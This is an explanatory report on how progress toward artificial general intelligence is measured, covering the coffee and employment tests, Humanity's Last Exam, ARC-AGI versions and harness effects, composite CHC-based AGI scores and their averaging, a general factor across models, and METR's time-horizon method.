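In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee (this version is from Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). It must find the kitchen, work out an unfamiliar coffee maker and cope if the filters have run out. Kitchens differ too much for memorised steps to be enough. But the test has no organiser, rules or time limit, and no robot is generally recognised as having passed it. The result can also be misleading, since a paralysed law professor would fail and a robot that passed might be useless outside a kitchen.

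The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in 2005, which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This is close to the definition of AGI that OpenAI later put in its charter, and it has the advantage of giving a scale instead of a yes or no.

Nobody has run Nilsson's test job by job, but several benchmarks sample office work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. It scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can automate a workflow with many steps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent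 on AutomationBench, according to figures collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That is a large gain for two months, though the model still failed nearly half the tasks.

Hiring offers more direct evidence. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to employers that boasted of replacing staff with AI and later quietly hired people again. Such rehiring counts against the strongest claims about automation, but it is a poor measure of ability, because an employer may reject a capable machine if a person is cheaper. The newspaper report that Marcus quotes mentions the cost of AI as well as its limitations.

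### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a more traditional examination, with about 2,500 doctoral-level questions in subjects from mathematics to classics. Each question has a short answer that a computer can mark. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. They collected questions from specialists and kept only those that the leading models of the time got wrong.

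The first models to take the test scored below 10 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to TecAdmin. The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates this rise. Models make some of their mistakes more or less at random, so a new model that was no better than the old ones would still get some of the selected questions right.

The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because some of the official answers may be wrong. FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted almost three in ten of the official answers. The organisers' review gave a lower figure. If even a tenth of the answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 90 percent.

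According to Live Science, experts regard a reliably excellent score on Humanity's Last Exam as a prerequisite for AGI. That makes sense only if AGI has to match the best specialist in every field. Almost everyone would fail the exam, so a machine could equal an ordinary adult in every respect and still fail it. The exam's creators wrote in their paper that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself indicate AGI or the ability to do independent research.

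### ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3

The first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of learning efficiency, came out in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to slide each object until it hits a wall. The solver has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid.

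Systems that have read a great deal have an advantage on exams such as Humanity's Last Exam. Chollet tried to remove that advantage with puzzles that require only ideas people acquire in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so a system can't succeed by recalling answers.

This defence worked against memorising but was weaker against brute force. In the first public contest, in 2020, the entries together solved about half of the hidden puzzles, many by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Language models did badly until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent in its most expensive setting. Science News reports Chollet's estimate that such a setting could cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $30 in an efficient one. This seriously qualified the result, because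 the test was meant to measure efficiency. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo also objected that the test may partly have measured how well a model reads images, since earlier language models could solve similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words.

The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used puzzles harder to solve by brute force. Systems that had done well on the first version scored in the low single digits. The winning entry in that year's contest, which limited teams' computing power, scored 24 percent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests.

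The third version, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. A player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. To set a baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special experience of puzzles. People could solve every game. ARC Prize also counted each player's actions, because a player who needs fewer actions has learned more from each one.

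| Version | Released | What the system must do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 20% (best contest entry, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with harder rules | Low single digits | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn a game without instructions | Below 1% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026, standard harness) |

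The leading models of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1 percent on the games, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 to 30.2 percent on 24 July. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software around it.

### One model, two scores

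ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes to itself through the game, but the rest of its reasoning is lost after every move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Business Standard said the standard test removes the model's memory after every move, which is slightly overstated because the notes survive.

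*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the score and cost of each run at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
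| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The model was the same throughout, so the 37-point gap between the best scores must come mostly from the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that with its reasoning switched off (top row), Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Within the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected its score.

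This suggests that the standard harness tests both whether a model can work out the game and whether it can write down everything it will need later. A poor result could come from weakness in either ability.

The adapter score is fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could also remember what they had just tried. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Constantin points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness.

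People can also build their own intelligence into a harness. In April 2026, when the best models still scored below 1 percent, ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* listed a harness with as much human intelligence built in as possible, which scored 95.3 percent on the public games. ARC Prize says the Provider Adapter only stores and compresses the model's own work, so Astra's 99.9 percent is a real achievement of the model together with a general-purpose memory.

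The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in an adapter and 70.3 percent in the standard harness, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent.

Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra met that standard for this kind of game.

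ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the games, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, and their rules and goals are fixed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true in a classroom or a negotiation. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its test in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

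### "AGI has arrived"

Some people in the industry drew a stronger conclusion from Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era", and in an interview he said he personally thought AGI was here. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". His post, as reported in Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, so it was partly an advertisement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, though he also said it was "sort of" here.

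Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. The AGI Society, which runs an annual research conference on AGI, therefore assessed Astra against the tests researchers had proposed. It published the assessment on 10 September as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Astra had taken several of the newer tests, including ARC-AGI-3. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It had not taken some of the older tests. The society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

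Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the society separated direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. The last distinction matters because Astra may have abilities that nobody has tested. The society also distinguished Astra's work from that of other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do.

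The society found that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra AGI, and said, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test, because of the word "general". He also strongly doubted that Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can.

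### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus answered Huang with a list that was already more than a year and a half old. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They regard eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and explain the characters' motives.
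2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
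9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Shortly before Astra came out, Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of the tasks. Afterwards, he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI.

The case for a higher count is stronger now. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task, although commercial video games are far larger than the games in that test. The tenth task has looked much more achievable since November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer could check. The proof is also relevant to the ninth task, but Alpöge guided the work, and the bet allows little or no human involvement.

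Three of the ten tasks require prize-level work, and a system must complete at least one of them to reach eight. Hardly anyone alive could do that. Human judges will also have to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar or how many small errors a biography may contain. Most benchmarks are easier to score than the tasks Marcus and Brundage chose, but they test less important abilities.

### Why a pass proves so little

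A system may pass a test because it was trained on the material. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) argues that every score combines ability with exposure. People don't consider an adult unintelligent for failing questions on an unfamiliar subject, and a model's high score may show only that the subject was in its training data. Science News reports that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to the data when its o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems.

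Keeping test questions secret helps, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that models used the correct colour codes for its grids without being given them, which suggests that their training data included ARC puzzles.

The need for automatic scoring also limits what a test can cover. Developers mostly test models on separate problems with known answers. At work, people often have to work out what the problem is and whether anyone can solve it, and decide when to give up. These abilities are hard to score, so most benchmarks leave them out.

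A deeper problem is *construct validity*, or how well a test measures what people say it measures. A test can be valid for people but not for machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that IQ scores often predict how people do at school and work, but that AI doesn't combine abilities the way people do. For example, models have answered doctoral-level science questions but failed to count the letters in a word, which a person who could answer those questions can easily do.

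In the 2026 ARC contest, a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was larger. The score was higher than the previous year's winner achieved on the private puzzles. If a model this small can solve a third of the puzzles, solving them does not require general intelligence.

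Tests also reach *saturation*, when leading systems score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. After the first ARC-AGI was released, systems took five years to score above 85 percent. They took at most sixteen months on the second version and just over five months on the third, though they have passed that level on the third only with an adapter. Scores drop with each replacement, so a low score on a new test may reflect how recently it was designed more than how far AI is from AGI. To track progress over many years, researchers combine several benchmarks or measure the length of the tasks that models can complete.

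Published scores usually show a system at its best. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that before Astra's launch, OpenAI gave journalists a draft that listed its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, but the public page then said 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's table includes both figures, 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort. The published score was the best of six runs in the more favourable harness. The difference is trivial here, but reporting the best run can matter elsewhere. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised OpenAI for "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes to the instructions, software or computing power until the score peaks.

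A peak score is also a poor guide to reliability in everyday use. Diario TI reports that OpenAI ran its evaluations in research settings or through its developer interface, and warned that Astra might behave differently in ChatGPT, where the instructions and tools differ. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

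An occasional error matters more when a system works alone. If a job has twenty steps and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time would finish the job correctly only 54 percent of the time. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better, but scores for single answers do not measure this ability.

### Are sceptics moving the goalposts?

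People who think AGI has arrived complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Forrester, a consultancy that considers Astra an early form of AGI, makes this complaint about Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It says he helped to develop a published definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right about how hard the tasks are, but its charge that he shifted the debate is weaker, because his bet on those tasks is older than the definition, which came out in 2025.

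The complaint that sceptics change the standard after models pass is mostly wrong for the newer tests. ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam stated what a high score would not prove before any model had achieved one. The complaint is stronger for the Turing test, which many people treated for decades as the standard for machine intelligence. But sceptics have a good reason to change their minds about that test too, since ELIZA's 23 percent is evidence against it.

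Chen and colleagues argue in *Nature* that language models already meet reasonable standards of general intelligence when judged by a series of increasingly demanding tests. A system that had only learned the tricks of one test should fail the others. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that the series is only as good as its tests, and that the tests do not all measure the same property.

Their reply is correct but does not refute the argument. Even flawed tests provide some evidence when their flaws differ, and it would be strange if conversation, doctoral-level science, unfamiliar games and mathematical proof had nothing in common. But the tests all take place on a screen, mostly in short sessions with a clear end. Passing more of them would provide little evidence about whether a system can keep learning for months or do a whole job without supervision.

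Sceptics can fairly claim that a test was too easy, but they should say in advance what result would change their minds. Marcus and Brundage have done this in a bet that runs until the end of 2027.

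## Can a single score show how close a system is to AGI?

Each test in the previous section measures a small part of what people can do. In October 2025, 33 researchers published a definition of AGI that covers ten broad abilities and adds the results into a single percentage, with 100 percent meaning AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. These totals depend on how the researchers combined the ten abilities and on whether tests designed for people work on machines.

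### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who studies how human abilities relate to one another, helped write it. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also ignores economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

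The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They gave people many different tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as linking two unrelated pieces of information in memory. Broad abilities, such as reasoning, are in the middle, and general intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

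Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each 10 points.

| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
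| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
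| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Graders decide by hand whether a system can do each kind of task, using the best questions available at the time. This makes the measure harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, but two graders can give the same system different totals. A score of 100 also requires more than the words "well-educated adult" suggest, because the paper describes it as mastery of everything tested, which many people with degrees would not reach.

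GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. The only domain where GPT-5 scored zero was long-term memory storage, but it also scored zero on some smaller tests within other domains, including those for visual reasoning and avoiding hallucinations (invented facts stated with confidence). *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz taken without the internet. Adam Khoja is also one of the definition's 33 authors.

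The domains also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott note that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, top models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given the same puzzles in words, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Models may therefore lose some reasoning points because they interpret images poorly, which also lowers their vision score.

Chatbots often seem to remember things despite the zero for memory, because a model can process a very long conversation at once or look up facts with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the lack of a lasting memory and become unworkable when a job takes weeks. But a model with added software that saved notes between sessions could pass some of the sample memory tasks, so the score depends partly on whether the grader tests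 the model alone or the whole product.

There seems to be no official score for any 2026 model. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 percent figure describes a model now well over a year old. Todd guessed early in 2026 that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100 in every domain.

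### What the average hides

If a system scores 100 in five domains and 10 in the other five, its arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 55. A system that scored 55 in every domain would have the same mean, even though the first system would be nearly useless at half of what people do. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 32 for the first system and 55 for the second.

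Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system could score 90 percent overall while having "amnesia". They nevertheless add up the parts as if strength in one could replace another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage. It earns nine points towards AGI for its speed, even if it can't retain anything between sessions. The smaller weights are odd too, since drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth one point, the same as planning.

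The most detailed alternative comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p:

**AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)**

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages the results over all p from −1 to 1 to get a coherence score.

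| Way of combining the scores | Five at 100, five at 10 | All ten at 55 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 55 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 32 | 55 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 18 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 33.5 | 55 | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

GPT-5 falls from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way, although its abilities are the same. Fourati considers 24 percent the more realistic figure, partly because it is closer to the 18 percent that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. That closeness is weak support, since percentages from two unrelated tests have no common scale.

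The coherence score also has a technical weakness. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean requires dividing by the scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on this replacement, which sets its memory score to one millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1 percent, the geometric mean would rise to about 39 and the coherence score would rise from 24 to about 36. Both replacements mean practically no memory, so a 12-point difference in the coherence score is hard to defend.

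Fourati also simulated a hypothetical "GPT-6?" (unrelated to the GPT-6 models that OpenAI later released) by raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 and leaving its other scores unchanged. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, while the coherence score rises from 24 to about 55 under Fourati's formula.

Penalising unevenness can also produce strange rankings. A system that scored 30 in every domain would have a coherence score of 30 and outrank GPT-5, although GPT-5 is at least as good in nine of the ten domains. The arithmetic mean avoids this but penalises a missing ability too little. Choosing between the two measures requires knowing how far one ability can make up for another in real work, and neither formula contains that information.

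### Do models have a general ability?

Averaging would be easier to justify if the abilities rose and fell together, as they do to some extent in people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and a single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the differences in people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

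Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42 percent of the possible scores existed, because new models are often not tested on old benchmarks and old models could not be tested on new ones. The main analysis therefore used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One common factor accounted for 90 percent of the differences in their scores.

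Much of that figure comes from models improving over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will appear related if the sample includes both old and new models. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the common factor's share fell to 77 percent. That is still higher than is usual in people, and close to the 66 percent that an earlier study found across 591 models. AI models therefore have a general intelligence factor in the sense that psychologists use the term.

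The "fall" in the title comes from comparing models released at about the same time. The common factor accounted for 92 percent of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies were mostly building larger versions of similar systems. Among models from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77 percent. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as companies adopted different designs and trained some models especially for code. But each of these two periods had only seven models with complete scores, and saturated benchmarks could also weaken the correlations. After September 2024, the share was 64 percent, based on just four models and four benchmarks. Statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any period that had enough data.

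Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others, since most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after the common factor is removed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test must then be below it on another. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The pairs that stayed positive may still be informative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

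A strong common factor makes it reasonable to rank models with one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index in the next section does, but the factor does not show how close any model is to AGI. Factor analysis measures differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all 39 models scored zero on a test of long-term memory, adding that test would leave the common factor looking just as strong.

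### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues, whose ten cognitive faculties appear in the section on definitions, do not calculate a total score. Their list differs from the one above mainly in treating attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition as separate faculties. It leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it separately.

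The protocol has three stages: test the system, test a sample of adults on the same tasks, and compare the two on each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability and be new to the system, and the tasks should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should audit the tasks and results. The adults should get the same instructions and tools as the system. Every comparison needs an estimate of its uncertainty, since a model can give very different answers to the same question.

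The human sample makes it possible to score a system by percentile, which shows how it compares with people. The earlier approach's percentage of tasks solved doesn't show this, because a system that solves 60 percent of a set of planning problems might be better or worse than almost everyone, depending on how hard the problems are.

Burnell and colleagues say that a serious weakness in any faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can, which is a reason to keep the ten results separate. They also say that researchers still know little about how much each faculty matters for practical work. Without that knowledge, any weights used to combine the results into a total would be guesses.

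A profile still involves averaging, because each faculty needs an overall score. Memory, for instance, includes both knowledge of facts and memory of particular events. A model that knew an encyclopedia by heart but forgot every conversation could get an average memory score, which would describe neither ability. Tools can also distort a score, because if a system can search the internet during a history test, the result measures its searching rather than its memory.

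So far the framework is mostly a plan. Half of its ten faculties lacked good tests when it came out in March 2026. Google DeepMind also opened a competition then for researchers to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, according to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026).

Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a stricter kind of profile, though only in theory. It would record a system's worst result in each family of tests. To reach a given level, the system would have to pass a threshold in every family, so strength in one could not make up for failure in another.

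### Do human tests work on machines?

The main objection to all these measures is that they rely on CHC theory, which describes how people differ from one another. The theory lets psychologists judge a person's broad ability from a few short tests. Machines do not combine abilities the way people do, as the previous section explained, so a machine might pass those tests and still fail related tasks. Psychologists say that a test has *measurement invariance* between two groups if the same score means the same thing in both. Evidence that a test works for people can't establish that its scores mean the same thing for machines.

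*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the approach partly sound. Because CHC theory existed long before the argument about AGI, nobody can rewrite it to get the verdict they want. But the result also depends on the researchers' choices about how to adapt the tests, whether to allow outside memory, and how to weight and add up the domain scores.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that correlated scores do not show that a model's abilities divide up as CHC theory proposes. It also describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires. The ranking did not match how the models behaved in practice, and for sexism and racism it ran the opposite way. This is a good reason for caution, but it applies less directly to ability tests, which score a model on the problems it solves rather than on its description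 of itself, which may be wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of the objection. They argue that human abilities are the natural place to start because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They treat their sample questions as necessary but not sufficient, accept that other weights would be reasonable, and recommend publishing the full profile because the total score "could be misleading".

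This is a good defence of the list, because if the question is whether a machine can do what an educated adult can, it doesn't matter whether its abilities are organised like a person's. It is a weaker defence of the scores, because passing a few planning tests may reveal much less about a machine's general ability to plan than about a person's. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) suggests keeping psychologists' methods of checking whether a test works, but designing the tests for machines. That would take far more work than adapting existing tests.

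### What the scores are still good for

Low scores are more informative than high ones. A system that fails memory tasks nearly every adult can do has not matched human abilities, whatever theory of intelligence is correct. A system with a high score may still fail at tasks the test left out. Todd suspects that even a score of 100 percent would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

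The separate scores can also show developers what to work on. Khoja and Hiscott reviewed the points GPT-5 missed and judged that ordinary engineering could probably recover most of them. On MindCube, a test of spatial navigation, OpenAI's models had improved from 38.8 percent with GPT-4o to 59.7 percent with GPT-5, still below the average person. The exception was long-term memory, which Khoja and Hiscott thought would take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

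A score also makes forecasts easier to check. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers later reshared the essay he wrote with Hiscott, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident. A fair check of his forecast would require grading new models with the same weights and rules on memory aids that produced the score of 57.

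## How fast has AI capability grown, and can its growth be measured?

In March 2025, the best public AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, the best public models could complete about half of those that take 27 hours. Both figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and many people treat its chart of such results as the main evidence that AI is improving exponentially. The research group Epoch AI instead combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, whose rise has been much closer to a straight line. The two measures rank models in roughly the same order, so their curves differ in shape largely because they use different scales.

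### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single decisions that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

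| Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster |

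METR then timed people on the tasks. The testers, who had about five years' relevant experience on average, made more than 800 attempts and worked for 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The researchers had no usable timing for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths.

Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

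**p = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes people.
- h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

Fitting the curve finds the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, h was 59 minutes, and the predicted chance of success was 80 percent on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 1 (using natural logarithms). With that β, the model would have a 20 percent chance on a task of nearly four hours. It would reach 95 percent only on tasks of about three minutes, although METR says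 it has too little data to measure success rates that high.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI system can work alone, which is a common misreading. When models succeed, they are usually much faster than people.

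### The record since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated the doubling time at 212 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

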